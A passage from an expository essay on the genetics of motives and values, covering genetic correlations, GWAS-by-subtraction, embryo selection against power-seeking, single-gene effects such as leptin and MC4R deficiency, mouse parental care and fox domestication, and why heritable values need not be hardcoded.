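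The results also depend on how one defines leadership. Song and colleagues scored each person's job by how much it required managing people and tasks. This score had a genetic correlation of only 0.57 with holding a leadership position. When they combined the two measures, the genetic correlation with intelligence rose from 0.20 to 0.48.

### What else changes under selection

Breeders who select for one trait usually change others, and they call the side effect a correlated response. If people with high scores on value X became the parents of the next generation, the expected changes in X and in another value, Y, would be

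RX = i × hX² × σX and

CRY = i × hX × hY × rG × σY.

Here, i is how many standard deviations the chosen parents are above average on X, and σX and σY are the standard deviations of the two values.

In a hypothetical case, two values, X and Y, are each 40 per cent heritable and have a genetic correlation of 0.6. If the parents average one standard deviation above the mean on X, their children's average will rise by 0.40 standard deviations on X and by 0.24 (0.6 × 0.40) on Y, although nobody selected for Y.

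Selection could avoid this side effect. The two values share 36 per cent (0.6²) of their genetic variance, so 64 per cent of the genetic variance in X is independent of Y. A breeder who knew every variant's true effect on both values could favour combinations that raise X and whose effects on Y cancel out. X would then change 80 per cent as much (the square root of 0.64) as it would if the breeder selected equally strongly for variants that raise X and ignored Y.

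Changing one value alone becomes harder with each further value that must stay constant. If X had a genetic correlation of 0.6 with each of two values that were genetically unrelated to each other, only 28 per cent of its genetic variance would be independent of both. The genetic correlations for leadership are mostly smaller. Its correlation with risk tolerance is 0.40, which leaves 84 per cent of the genetic variance in leadership independent of risk tolerance.

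According to *Genetic correlations of direct and indirect genetic components of social dominance*, breeding cattle for dominance has also made the cows reproduce less efficiently and given them more masculine bodies. Breeders might prevent some of these side effects by selecting for fertility at the same time.

### Subtracting one trait from another

Geneticists have already separated two human traits statistically. Demange, Malanchini and colleagues (2021) wanted to find variants that affect how long people stay in education through traits other than cognitive ability, such as curiosity or self-control. Genetic datasets had no consistent measures of these traits, so the researchers took the results of a GWAS of schooling in 1.1 million people and removed the part that a GWAS of cognitive tests in 258,000 people could explain. They call this method GWAS-by-subtraction.

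Their model has two hidden factors, Cog and NonCog. Cog affects both test performance and schooling, NonCog affects only schooling, and the model fixes the genetic correlation between them at zero. For each variant,

βtest = 0.4465 × βCog and

βschool = 0.2237 × βCog + 0.2565 × βNonCog.

Solving for the variant's effect on NonCog gives

βNonCog = (βschool − 0.50 × βtest) / 0.2565.

The method subtracts about half of a variant's effect on test performance from its effect on schooling. A variant that raises schooling by 0.010 and test performance by 0.020 has no effect on NonCog, because half of 0.020 is 0.010. If another variant raises schooling by 0.010 without affecting test performance, the method attributes its whole effect on schooling to NonCog.

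NonCog accounted for 57 per cent of the genetic variance in schooling. The calculation is the same as in the invented case. The model implies a genetic correlation of 0.657 between schooling and test performance, and 1 − 0.657² is 0.57. The researchers found 157 loci for NonCog. In other samples, a polygenic score for NonCog predicted schooling as well as one for Cog did.

The separation was incomplete, however. The NonCog score also predicted IQ, with a standardised effect of 0.17 compared with 0.29 for the Cog score, and NonCog had a genetic correlation of 0.31 with childhood IQ. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* attributes this to the use of a single short cognitive test. Any ability that the test missed would end up in NonCog, making the name inaccurate. *Genetic associations between non-cognitive skills and academic achievement over development* extends the model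 with measures of memory, processing speed, executive function and reaction time. That should remove more of the remaining ability, but any ability that these measures also miss would stay in NonCog.

Subtracting one trait can also reveal genetic correlations that it had masked. NonCog had a genetic correlation of 0.26 with schizophrenia, whereas Cog had one of −0.22. NonCog was also genetically correlated with bipolar disorder (0.27) and obsessive–compulsive disorder (0.31). Anyone who selected embryos for NonCog, hoping for more diligent pupils with unchanged test scores, would also be selecting for a slightly higher risk of these disorders.

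The method works for other pairs of traits. *Genetic associations with educational fields* uses it to find variants associated with the field people study, separately from how many years they study. With enough data, researchers could similarly subtract the genetic influences on extraversion and risk tolerance from those on how much people value power.

### Why statistical separation doesn't require a separate circuit

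Demange and colleagues tested whether Cog and NonCog, which have no genetic correlation, depend on different types of cell in the nervous system. They used 265 sets of genes, each characteristic of one type of cell. In 95 of these sets, variants were especially likely to affect NonCog. The pattern for Cog was very similar, with a correlation of 0.85 across the sets, and they found no type of cell that mattered more for one than for the other. Some individual genes affected Cog and NonCog in the same direction and some in opposite directions, much as variants A and B do. Finer measurements might still reveal separate circuits within the same types of cell.

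Kevin Mitchell's *Innate* (2018) gives reasons to expect such overlap. Some genes are for eye colour in a straightforward sense, because they encode enzymes that make pigment in the iris. Sociability has no genes of this kind, because it depends on neural circuits that thousands of genes help to build, and a variant in any of those genes could affect how the circuits work. Because natural selection acts on the final behaviour, a variant may count as a gene "for sociability" in evolutionary terms, even though the protein involved may have a routine job in cells all over the brain. Mitchell adds that the circuits also overlap, since the same cells and regions take part in different tasks by communicating with different partners.

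This is typical of common variants and complex functions, but there may be exceptions, such as whatever genetic differences make the isolation cells more active in some strains of mice than in others.

But if the learning accounts are right, even a variant that altered a single drive or learning rate could affect many values, because each value develops from many drives and learning rates together. In the example of Nadia and Ruth, a variant that strengthened the drive to be admired would make Nadia want power more and Ruth more devoted to scholarship. The variant would change only one drive, but across the population it would strengthen different values, depending on what the people around each child admired.

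Byrnes illustrates this with imaginary chess programs that are identical except for their rewards. One gets a small bonus for each enemy piece on the right side of the board at the end of the game, and another loses points for each pawn it captures. Each program plays 40 million games against itself. Two programs with the same rewards will play alike, so their style is heritable. Yet no simple rule connects the rewards to a habit such as luring out the opponent's bishop, because many different rewards can make that move worthwhile. If human values arise in a similar way, a variant that changed only one of them would be a rare coincidence.

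### Selecting against power-seeking

Parents may, in principle, be able to use embryo selection or gene editing to at least partly achieve the goal of making a child less interested in power but otherwise the same. Most of the known genetic correlations are well below 1, and statistically subtracting the genetic effects on one trait from those on another has worked for schooling. Polygenic scores for personality also predict differences between siblings about as well as differences between strangers, which matters because parents choosing an embryo are choosing between siblings.

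The likely change is small, though. If a score explains a share R² of the variation in a trait, choosing the lowest-scoring of n embryos lowers the trait by about

d × √(R²/2)

standard deviations, where d is how far the lowest of n random draws usually falls below the average. R² is halved because siblings' scores vary only half as much as strangers' do. For ten embryos, d is 1.54. No score for power exists, but that of Song and colleagues for leadership explained 0.04 per cent of the variation, which gives a change of 0.02 standard deviations. The extraversion score, which explains 3.6 per cent, gives 0.21.

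Mitchell mentions research on making eggs from stem cells, which could allow parents to choose from hundreds of embryos. With 200 embryos, the changes would be 0.04 and 0.37 standard deviations. He points out that chance in brain development limits how well any genetic score can predict one child's traits.

Selecting for one trait could change others, as leadership illustrates. In the combined measure used by Song and colleagues, leadership had genetic correlations of −0.42 with anxiety, −0.30 with symptoms of depression and 0.26 with subjective well-being. Choosing embryos with low leadership scores would therefore tend to produce slightly more anxious and less contented people. Subtracting the genetic influences that leadership shares with schooling or income might help, because this made the links with anxiety and depression much weaker. But subtracting those shared with income also changed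 the genetic correlation with physical exercise from 0.28 to −0.15. The side effects would depend on which traits the designers of the score decided to subtract, and they might not think to measure some relevant traits, such as the courage to report a superior's crimes.

The designers would also have to decide what kind of power-seeking to reduce. A questionnaire on values would be more relevant than a job title, but it might not distinguish people who want admiration from people who enjoy being feared. A GWAS would combine the variants behind both drives and give the most weight to the drive that was more common among the participants. If that was the desire for admiration, parents could have a child who was less interested in high office but also cared less about other people's disapproval. This argument depends on Byrnes's speculative account of the drives, but testing the score only against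 other questionnaires could easily fail to detect such a side effect.

Gene editing could go further than selection because it isn't limited to the variants that the parents carry. But it needs more precise knowledge than a GWAS usually provides, because editing the wrong variant in a cluster would achieve nothing. If the variants that affect how much people value power were about as weak as those found for extraversion, which have a median effect of 0.009 standard deviations per copy, a change of 0.4 standard deviations would require about 44 edits, all to the right variants. Mitchell warns that any one of these edits could affect several systems in ways nobody can predict.

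The effects of the variants also might not keep adding up. Suppose that most people react slightly too little to signs that they have upset someone. Each variant that strengthens the reaction would look useful in a GWAS, but 40 of them together might produce a person who can't bear to disagree with anybody. Supporters of editing reply that the effects of common variants add up well for many traits within the normal human range. Lowering desire for power by 0.4 standard deviations would stay well within that range. A child who would otherwise have been average would be at about the 34th percentile, still above about a third of people.

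## Genetic changes that strongly alter one motive

Each common variant linked to personality shifts a trait by about a hundredth of a standard deviation, but some rare mutations have far larger effects. *Impact of Genetic Variations and Epigenetic Mechanisms on the Risk of Obesity* describes how researchers in 1997 traced the extreme obesity of two children of Pakistani origin to a single missing letter of DNA. Both children had inherited the broken gene from each parent and were hungry nearly all the time.

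If one mutation can strongly alter hunger, another might similarly alter the desire for power. To judge whether a mutation's effect is limited to one motive, we need to know what changed in the DNA, how this affected the body or brain, which motive became stronger or weaker, and what else changed. There are few cases where all four are well established.

### Hunger

The broken gene normally encodes leptin, a hormone that fat cells release into the blood. *One-year metreleptin in Colombian sisters with congenital leptin deficiency* explains that leptin acts on two groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. It activates one group, which contains a protein called POMC and suppresses appetite, and quiets the other, which increases appetite. When somebody loses fat, their leptin falls and they want to eat more. A child who can't make leptin therefore has the appetite of a starving person, however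 much fat they carry.

According to *Hypothalamic obesity*, people with such mutations feel an intense drive to eat, find food highly rewarding and rarely feel full. Fat can make up 55 to 60 per cent of their body weight. Researchers have found no measurable difference in these patients' resting energy use, so overeating probably explains most of the weight gain.

Patients' response to treatment is strong evidence that the missing hormone is the cause. *Management of Childhood Obesity* reports that weight-loss programmes and psychotherapy don't help these patients, while leptin injections greatly reduce their preoccupation with food. In *Effects of recombinant leptin therapy in a child with congenital leptin deficiency*, Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues (1999) treated a nine-year-old girl who weighed 94.4 kilograms, and she lost 16.4 kilograms in a year. *Severe Early-Onset Obesity Due to Bioinactive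 Leptin Caused by a p.N103K Mutation* describes a brother and sister with a different one-letter change. They had leptin in their blood, but it didn't work, and injections of normal leptin quickly improved their eating.

Leptin also affects how people respond to things they have learned about. In *Leptin regulates striatal regions and human eating behavior* (2007), Farooqi and colleagues showed pictures of food to two adolescents who lacked the hormone. Before treatment, they liked nearly everything they saw, even straight after a meal, and the pictures activated a part of the striatum involved in reward. After seven days of leptin, they responded this way only when they had not eaten. The hormone evidently adjusts how rewarding people find pictures of foods such as pizza, even though no gene encodes what those foods look like.

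Patients without leptin are also prone to dangerous infections, because some of their immune cells work poorly, and they don't go through puberty. *Impaired Leptin Signalling in Obesity* reports that treatment corrects the hormonal problem as well as the hunger. Few of these other effects are changes in motives, though a patient who never reaches puberty will presumably have less sexual desire. Children with the condition can also become aggressive when somebody refuses them food, but hunger itself may explain the aggression.

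The signal from the fat cells passes through several molecules before it produces the feeling of fullness, and mutations can disable any of them. The POMC neurons release a fragment of the POMC protein that activates the melanocortin-4 receptor (MC4R) on other neurons. Mutations that disable later steps tend to impair fewer unrelated functions.

| What the mutation disables | Main effects besides hunger | Response to treatment |
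|---|---|---|
| Leptin | Weak immunity, absent puberty | Leptin injections reduce hunger and restore puberty |
| The leptin receptor | Weak immunity, absent puberty | Leptin has no effect, but a drug that activates MC4R often helps |
| POMC | Too little cortisol, often red hair | A drug that activates MC4R usually helps |
| MC4R | Faster growth in childhood, high insulin, more muscle as well as fat | The same drug helps less |

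Responses to treatment confirm the order of the steps. *Leptin Receptor b (LEPRb) Mutations Disrupt Hypothalamic Control of the Reproductive Axis* notes that very high doses of leptin don't help people whose receptors can't detect it. Setmelanotide, a drug that activates MC4R directly, bypasses the earlier steps. In a year-long trial by Karine Clément and colleagues (2020), 8 of 10 people with POMC deficiency and 5 of 11 with a faulty leptin receptor lost at least a tenth of their weight. *Evaluation of a melanocortin-4 receptor (MC4R) agonist (Setmelanotide) in MC4R deficiency* describes a 28-day trial in people with a mutation in MC4R itself. They also lost weight, but less than patients with POMC defects, as expected if the drug acts on the faulty receptor.

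POMC mutations have wider effects because cells cut the POMC protein into several hormones. One of these makes the adrenal glands release cortisol, and another influences hair colour. Mutations in MC4R leave both functions intact. *Genetic determinants of obesity* attributes about 2 to 5 per cent of severe obesity to MC4R mutations, and adds that people with them usually have normal puberty and adrenal glands. One faulty copy of MC4R is often enough to cause obesity, whereas leptin deficiency requires two faulty copies of the leptin gene.

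MC4R is therefore the best human candidate for a gene with an isolated effect on one motive, though that motive isn't quite what people mean by hunger. In *Divergent effects of central melanocortin signalling on fat and sucrose preference* (2016), van der Klaauw, Keogh and colleagues let people eat freely from dishes that differed in fat or sugar. Those with MC4R mutations had a much stronger preference for high-fat food than other people of the same weight, but a weaker preference for high-sugar food. Mice without the receptor show the same combination. Byrnes's warning that innate circuits needn't correspond to English words for motives applies even here, since no ordinary word describes wanting more fat and less sugar.

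These findings don't extend to most overweight people. *Precision Pharmacotherapy for Childhood Obesity* points out that most people with obesity have plenty of leptin, and that extra leptin is not a general treatment. Leptin deficiency shows that one gene can have a very large effect on hunger, but it explains almost none of the variation in hunger across the population.

### Friendliness towards strangers

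Williams syndrome affects roughly one person in 7,500 to 10,000. It occurs when one copy of chromosome 7 lacks a stretch of about 1.5 million DNA letters containing some 25 to 28 genes. Many children with the syndrome will walk up to a stranger and start a conversation. In *Everybody in the world is my friend*, Teresa Doyle and colleagues (2004) asked parents about their children's sociability. Children with Williams syndrome were more willing to approach strangers than either typical children or children with Down syndrome, so intellectual disability alone doesn't explain the friendliness.

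The deletion has many other effects. Most people with Williams syndrome have a mild or moderate intellectual disability. Many have narrowed arteries near the heart, because the deletion removes the gene for elastin, the protein that makes artery walls stretchy. People with a mutation in that gene alone can have the same narrowing without being unusually sociable. Anxiety is common too. Ovsanna Leyfer and colleagues (2006) assessed 119 children with the syndrome and diagnosed a specific phobia, such as a fear of loud noises, in 54 per cent and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 65 per cent.

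The mixture of friendliness and anxiety makes it hard to identify which motive has changed. A child might approach strangers because company is especially rewarding, or because strangers aren't frightening. Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues (2005) scanned 13 people with Williams syndrome whose intelligence was in the normal range. Their amygdala responded less than other people's to threatening faces but more to threatening scenes, such as a fire. This suggests that the deletion reduces fear of people while increasing fear of other things. If so, it could make children friendlier without strengthening the need for company that isolation cells produce in mice.

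Among the genes missing in Williams syndrome, one candidate for the greatest influence on behaviour is *GTF2I*, whose protein helps to switch many other genes on and off. Boaz Barak and colleagues (2019) deleted it from one type of neuron in the forebrains of mice. The mice became more sociable but also more anxious, and had less of the fatty insulation around their nerve fibres. People with an extra copy of the whole region, by contrast, often suffer from social or separation anxiety, so both missing and extra copies evidently affect behaviour. But deleting even one gene from one type of cell altered at least two motives in mice, so Williams syndrome is a poor example of a genetic change that affects only one motive.

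### Fear

Urbach-Wiethe disease results from mutations in both copies of *ECM1*, a gene for a protein found between cells, especially in the skin. Patients have a hoarse voice and thickened skin. In some of them, mineral deposits gradually destroy the amygdala on both sides of the brain.

The best-known patient, a woman known as S.M., has almost no fear of external dangers. In *The human amygdala and the induction and experience of fear* (2011), Justin Feinstein and colleagues took her to a pet shop, where she held a snake and repeatedly asked to touch more dangerous ones, although she had said she hated snakes. They also took her through a haunted house and showed her horror films. She was curious and excited but reported no fear. Her other emotions seemed largely normal.

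Feinstein and colleagues (2013) then asked S.M. and two other patients with similar damage to take a breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which feels like suffocating. All three panicked, compared with 3 of 12 people with undamaged brains. The amygdala therefore isn't necessary for every kind of fear. It receives information about threats that people see and hear, while other circuits, probably including some in the brainstem, can respond to chemical changes inside the body. *Brain sites involved in endogenous analgesia* reports that animals can show organised defensive behaviour without input from above the brainstem.

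The loss of fear also affects choices that people wouldn't usually call fearful. Daniel Kennedy and colleagues (2009) found that S.M. was comfortable standing about 34 centimetres from another person, less than half the average distance of 76 centimetres. Benedetto De Martino and colleagues (2010) found that she and another patient lacked the usual reluctance to accept bets in which they could lose as much money as they could win. The effect is isolated if one counts only the drive that changed, but not if one counts everything that drive influences.

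The damage varies among people with the disease. David Terburg and colleagues (2012) studied five patients whose damage was limited to one part of the amygdala. These patients reacted more strongly than usual to fearful faces, the opposite of what one would expect from S.M.'s case. *ECM1* normally has no specific role in fear, and the fearlessness depends on where the deposits happen to form. The disease is good evidence that the brain can lose one kind of fear and keep other emotions, but little evidence that a gene could be tuned to strengthen or weaken fear alone.

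### Caring for young

Natural selection has made some changes of this kind in wild mice. The oldfield mouse is monogamous, and fathers build nests, lick the pups and huddle over them about as much as mothers do. Males of a closely related species, the deer mouse, mate with several females and do little for their young. The two species can interbreed in the laboratory, so researchers can look for the DNA responsible for the difference.

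Bendesky, Kwon and colleagues (2017), in *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice*, swapped pups between deer mice and oldfield mice. When the pups grew up, they mostly cared for their young as their own species does, so they had not learned the difference from their foster parents. The researchers then crossed the two species and bred the hybrids with each other. Each of the 769 mice in the second generation had a different mixture of the two species' DNA. If mice with oldfield DNA at a certain place in the genome built better nests, a variant near that place probably affected nest building.

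They found 12 regions that influenced parental behaviour, 8 of which had different effects in males and females. Some affected several kinds of care, such as one on chromosome 12 that influenced how much fathers huddled over, licked and retrieved their pups. But two other regions had a detectable effect only on nest building. The hybrids' behaviour fitted this division. Fathers that licked their pups a lot usually huddled over them a lot too (a correlation of 0.88), whereas nest building had correlations of only 0.22 to 0.43 with the other kinds of care.

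The genomic region most strongly linked to nest building contained about 500 genes, including one that encodes vasopressin, a hormone that also acts as a signal in the brain. This gene was 2.8 times as active in the hypothalamus of deer mice, the poorer builders, as in that of oldfield mice. When the researchers injected vasopressin into the brains of 13 oldfield mothers and 14 fathers, both sexes built worse nests but licked, huddled over and retrieved their pups as before. Oxytocin, a very similar molecule, had no measurable effect on their nests. In ordinary laboratory mice, silencing vasopressin neurons in one part of the hypothalamus increased nest building, and stimulating them reduced it.

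Of these cases, this one comes closest to a full set of answers. The two species' DNA differs near the vasopressin gene, the gene's activity differs in the brain, and changing the amount of vasopressin alters one behaviour without changing related behaviours. The effect also depends on context, because the DNA region made no detectable difference before the mice mated. It didn't seem to work by making the mice anxious, although vasopressin can do so in rodents. More recently, *Cellular evolution of the hypothalamic preoptic area of behaviorally divergent deer mice* found that the two species also differ in how many vasopressin neurons they have in a nearby part of the brain.

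Bendesky and colleagues had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a region only if it explained at least 4 per cent of the variation in a behaviour within one sex. A region with a large effect on nest building and a small effect on licking could therefore seem to affect only nest building. They also haven't shown which letter of DNA makes the vasopressin gene less active, or ruled out every neighbouring gene.

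Biologists have long expected evolution to change receptors more often than hormones. A hormone reaches many kinds of cell, so a change in its amount should have many effects, while a change in where its receptor appears can affect only one circuit. The human hunger mutations fit this expectation, since faults in POMC have wider effects than faults in MC4R. Vasopressin fits less well, because it also helps the kidneys retain water, and Bendesky and colleagues leave open how a gene with so many functions came to change only one part of parental behaviour.

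A later study of the same two species, Natalie Niepoth and colleagues' *Evolution of a novel adrenal cell type that promotes parental care* (2024), found a change with broader effects on parenting. Relative to body weight, the adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, are about six times as heavy in oldfield mice as in deer mice. The oldfield mice's glands also contain a type of cell not previously seen in any animal. These cells make large amounts of an enzyme that helps to produce the hormone 20α-OHP. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *New cell type promotes parental care in mice* (2024), the gene for this enzyme is 3,200 times as active in oldfield mice as in deer mice.

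*Some Mice May Owe Their Monogamy to a Newly Evolved Type*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, reports that 17 per cent of deer mice given the hormone groomed their pups and carried them back to the nest. None of the untreated deer mice did both. The hormone also increased parental care in oldfield mice. It didn't strengthen their preference for their partner over other mice or change how anxious they were, according to Fernando Martínez García, a neuroanatomist who commented on the work for Science Media Centre Spain. He found the lack of effect on pair bonds hard to understand because caring fathers and lasting pairs usually go together in nature. Still, the result suggests that one hormone can change parenting without changing attachment to a mate.

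The hormone's effect may be specific, but the genetic change behind it is not small. In the new cells, 194 genes are much more active than in other adrenal cells, and the new layer of the gland presumably took several mutations to evolve. The researchers estimate that the layer evolved within the past 20,000 years. Humans also produce 20α-OHP, but nobody has shown that it affects how they care for their children.

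### Digging and fleeing

The same two species also dig different burrows, and fostering doesn't erase the difference. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, while deer mice dig a short burrow with one way out. In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Jesse Weber, Brant Peterson and Hopi Hoekstra (2013) found that first-generation hybrids dug like oldfield mice. They then mated these hybrids with deer mice, producing about 270 offspring with varying amounts of oldfield DNA.

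Among these offspring, three regions of the genome influenced the length of the entrance tunnel, and one influenced whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel. Some mice dug a short entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, which suggests that the complex burrow evolved as a combination of separate habits. These genetic effects are surprisingly specific for such a complex behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show what changed in the brain. It also doesn't show whether the mice differ in a motive, such as how much they enjoy digging, or in the movements they make once they begin.

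For fear responses, by contrast, researchers have found the circuit but not the DNA. Baier, Reinhard and colleagues (2025), in *The neural basis of species-specific defensive behaviour in Peromyscus mice*, showed mice a dark disc that expanded overhead like a diving bird. They varied how strongly the disc stood out from the background and also tried a threatening sound.

| Threat | Deer mice that fled | Oldfield mice that fled |
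|---|---|---|
| Faint disc (32% contrast) | 10 of 27 | 12 of 41 |
| Clearer disc (72% contrast) | 24 of 25 | 6 of 28 |
| Darkest disc (100% contrast) | 25 of 27 | 22 of 32 |
| Rising ultrasound | 12 of 24 | 1 of 19 |

Both species can freeze or flee, but oldfield mice need about twice as strong a threat before they run. This may suit the open fields where they live, since a running mouse is easy to see there. Deer mice live among dense plants. Neurons that receive visual signals responded to the disc in much the same way in both species. The difference appears further on, in the dorsal periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain that helps start an escape. When the researchers used light to activate neurons there, deer mice tended to speed up and oldfield mice to slow down. Silencing the area in deer mice delayed their escape until it matched that of oldfield mice.

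Baier and colleagues tested mice born in the laboratory, so the difference is probably inherited, but they didn't cross the species to look for the variants responsible. They propose that signals which inhibit the escape neurons have become stronger in oldfield mice. A genetic change to one such signal might affect only the decision to flee. But nobody has mapped the variants, and they could also influence burrowing, parental care or some unmeasured trait.

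### Breeding foxes for tameness

A large change in a motive doesn't require any single powerful gene. In 1959, the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for friendliness to humans. According to *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, he started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. In each generation, the experimenters bred only about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females, choosing animals that approached people, whined and wagged their tails.

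Lyudmila Trut, who worked with Belyaev and later ran the experiment, reported the results in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were in the tamest class, which sought human contact and licked the experimenters like dogs. That share rose to 35 per cent by the twentieth generation and later to between 70 and 80 per cent.

The breeder's equation shows why this could happen so quickly. Choosing the top 5 per cent of males and the top 20 per cent of females gives parents averaging about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. If additive genetic differences explained 35 per cent of the variation in tameness, each generation would become tamer by 1.7 × 0.35, or about 0.6 standard deviations. Ten generations would add about six standard deviations if the genetic variation didn't run out. Many variants with small effects would be enough to produce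 this change. Anna Kukekova and colleagues (2018) compared the DNA of 30 foxes from tame, aggressive and unselected lines and found 103 regions that differed between the lines, though some of these differences could have arisen by chance rather than selection.

The foxes changed in other ways too. *Being a Dog* reports that tame foxes have much less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood. Trut also found that white patches and curly tails were more common in tame foxes. About 12 per cent of them had a white star on the forehead, compared with 0.7 per cent of other farm foxes. Writers often describe these changes, together with floppy ears, as a domestication syndrome that comes with tameness. Floppy ears are a weak example, since Trut found them in 0.23 per cent of the tame foxes and 0.17 per cent of the others.

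The foxes' ancestry is another reason to doubt this story. *Fear and Foxes* explains that the experiment's founding foxes descended from animals on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had already bred them for fur and for the ability to reproduce in captivity. *Being a Dog* describes the Canadian stock as selected for docility for more than 50 generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord et al., 2020) argues that some of the famous traits, including white patches, were present in Canadian foxes decades before Belyaev began his experiment.

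This history matters for claims about how fast a wild animal can become tame and whether tameness causes the other traits. White patches could have become more common by chance in a small breeding population. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes that the shared traits of domestic animals come from changes in how they reproduce. The dispute weakens the claim that tameness is heritable much less, because the tame line diverged both from unselected farm foxes of similar ancestry and from a line bred for aggression.

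"Tameness" may also cover several motives. The foxes could be less afraid of people, less aggressive, less sensitive to stress in general or more eager for company. Selection for tame behaviour would favour any variant that produced it. Pope cited fox domestication as evidence that reward circuits vary genetically. The evidence is consistent with that claim, but it doesn't distinguish changes in reward circuits from changes in fear circuits.

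### Where specific effects are easiest to find

The most specific effects in these cases involve a hormone or other chemical signal, a receptor, or an evolutionarily old circuit in the hypothalamus or brainstem. This makes sense because a mutation can change the amount of leptin in the blood, or the number of MC4R receptors on a neuron, without containing any information about what food looks like. The relevant cells also form in much the same place in every animal, unlike the cells that represent many learned concepts.

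But altering a hormone doesn't guarantee a specific effect. Leptin also influences immunity and puberty, and POMC influences hair colour. Specificity seems to depend more on how many jobs the altered molecule does in the cells where the mutation changes it. A mutation in a general protein, such as the one *ECM1* encodes, can affect a motive only as part of a much wider disease. Deleting 25 genes at once, as in Williams syndrome, is also likely to affect other traits.

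The mouse burrows may be an exception to this pattern. One region of the genome influences the escape tunnel, which is fairly complicated, and the effect has not been traced to a hormone or an old circuit. The region could still act through something simpler that researchers have not identified, such as how long a mouse keeps digging after it has made a nest chamber. If later work instead found a circuit that represented the shape of the burrow, genes would look more capable of specifying complicated goals than this pattern suggests.

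The pattern may also partly reflect which motives scientists can study. Researchers can test and score a mouse's nest building in under an hour, and a doctor will notice a six-year-old who never stops eating. But mice can't answer a questionnaire about abstract values, such as Schwartz's. Drives would therefore dominate the list of known genetic effects even if genes influenced abstract values just as precisely.

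### Whether any variant does this to an abstract value

None of these genes has a comparably specific effect on how much people value power, equality, tradition or justice. Two human examples come somewhat closer than the rest. In the first, Han Brunner and colleagues (1993) found a mutation in a Dutch family that disabled the gene for monoamine oxidase A, an enzyme that breaks down serotonin, dopamine and other chemical messengers. The affected men were prone to aggressive outbursts, and some had committed arson or attempted rape. But they also had mild intellectual disability and tended to react violently to fear or frustration. The mutation seems to have affected their impulse control more than what they valued.

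The second example concerns attitudes to race. In *Absence of racial, but not gender, stereotyping in Williams syndrome children*, Andreia Santos, Meyer-Lindenberg and Christine Deruelle (2010) showed pictures of people to 20 children with Williams syndrome and 20 typical children. The typical children tended to link good qualities with light skin and bad ones with dark skin. The children with the syndrome did not, although they held the usual stereotypes about boys and girls.

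The researchers suggest that racial stereotypes depend on fear of unfamiliar people, which Williams syndrome reduces, while gender stereotypes don't. If they are right, the deletion affects one stereotype and not the other because it alters a drive, which changes what children learn from the society around them. The sample was small, and lacking a racial stereotype is different from valuing equality.

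A direct search has found nothing so far, but it was limited. Hatemi's study of political ideology, which includes attitudes to equality, was large enough to detect a common variant that explained, say, half a per cent of the variation, but it would have missed almost any rare one. The much larger studies of personality didn't measure Schwartz's values.

Rare variants with strong effects on a value could easily have escaped attention. Researchers usually discover strong-effect mutations because the carriers are ill, and people don't see a doctor because they care little about power. Suppose that one person in 5,000 carried a variant that lowered the wish for power by a full standard deviation. A sample of 500,000 people would include about 100 carriers. The standard error of their average would be about 0.1 standard deviations, so an effect ten times as large would stand out even after correction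 for millions of tests. UK Biobank is big enough for this study, but its volunteers would have to complete a questionnaire about values.

Such a discovery would be much stronger evidence for the hardcoded-values view if carriers were also tested for drives that could produce the same result. People might score low on power because they are timid, indifferent to admiration or easily tired. If a carrier was bold, sociable, healthy and eager for praise but still saw no appeal in being in charge, that would be hard to explain by a change in any drive that researchers have linked to genes so far.

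## Why heritable does not mean hardcoded

No known genetic variant alters how much people value power or equality without also affecting their other motives. Yet most of the values measured in twin studies are heritable. Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that this heritability is enough to show that people don't learn their values from a few simple rewards.

### Miller's argument

Miller aimed the argument at shard theory. It has five steps:

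1. Genetic differences explain some of the variation in every value that psychologists can measure reliably, including political, religious and moral ones.
2. Growing up in the same home does little to make people's adult values alike.
3. Genes often matter more as people get older. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20 per cent in infancy to about 80 per cent in adulthood, and some heritable traits, such as mate preferences and voting habits, appear only in adolescence or later.
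4. Brain scans show genetic influences on structure and connections throughout the cortex, as well as in the older regions beneath it.
5. If people learned their values from simple rewards, in a cortex that started out random, none of this should be true. Shard theory is therefore wrong, at least as it stands.

Miller was moderately confident in this conclusion and thought a revised version of shard theory might survive. He also acknowledged that behavioural genetics explains why people differ, not how a trait develops. Shard theory is about how values develop, so the argument depends on whether the first four steps can support a conclusion about development.

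### Arms, divorce and red hair

Turkheimer (2016) puts the heritability of having two arms at 0 per cent, even though the trait is about as genetic as a trait can be in the everyday sense of the word. In *Heritability*, Byrnes explains why by imagining that everyone had the same DNA. Eye colour would vary much less than it does now. The number of arms would vary almost as much as now, because most people with a missing arm presumably lost it in an accident. Native language would vary exactly as much as now, so its heritability is also zero. A trait can therefore have zero heritability whether genes build it or people learn it entirely from others.

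Divorce is heritable, but few people would claim that the brain has a circuit for it. In a country that forbade divorce, its heritability would fall to zero without a change in anyone's DNA. Victor Jockin, Matt McGue and David Lykken (1996) found that genetic influences on personality accounted for 30 per cent of the heritability of divorce in women and 42 per cent in men. The rest presumably comes from other traits that can strain a marriage or make it easier to leave, such as health, looks and earning power.

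Turkheimer calls a finding of this kind a weak genetic explanation, meaning that genetic differences are somehow correlated with the outcome. A strong explanation identifies the genetic mechanism. In Huntington's disease, for example, a mutation in one gene causes both dementia and involuntary movements, which would otherwise seem unrelated. He compares saying that a trait is under "genetic influence" to saying that crime is under "demographic influence" because cities with similar populations have similar crime rates. The correlation is real, but it doesn't explain how the crimes come about.

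Genes can also affect an outcome by changing how other people treat a child. Christopher Jencks imagined a society that neglects red-haired children. A twin study there would find that poor school results were heritable, even though the gene variants affect hair colour and the harm comes from parents, classmates and teachers. Geneticists call this an evocative gene–environment correlation, because the child's inherited traits evoke the treatment. It happens in real families. Thomas O'Connor and colleagues (1998) found that adopted children whose birth mothers had a history of antisocial behaviour received harsher parenting from their adoptive parents than other adopted children did, presumably because they were more difficult to raise.

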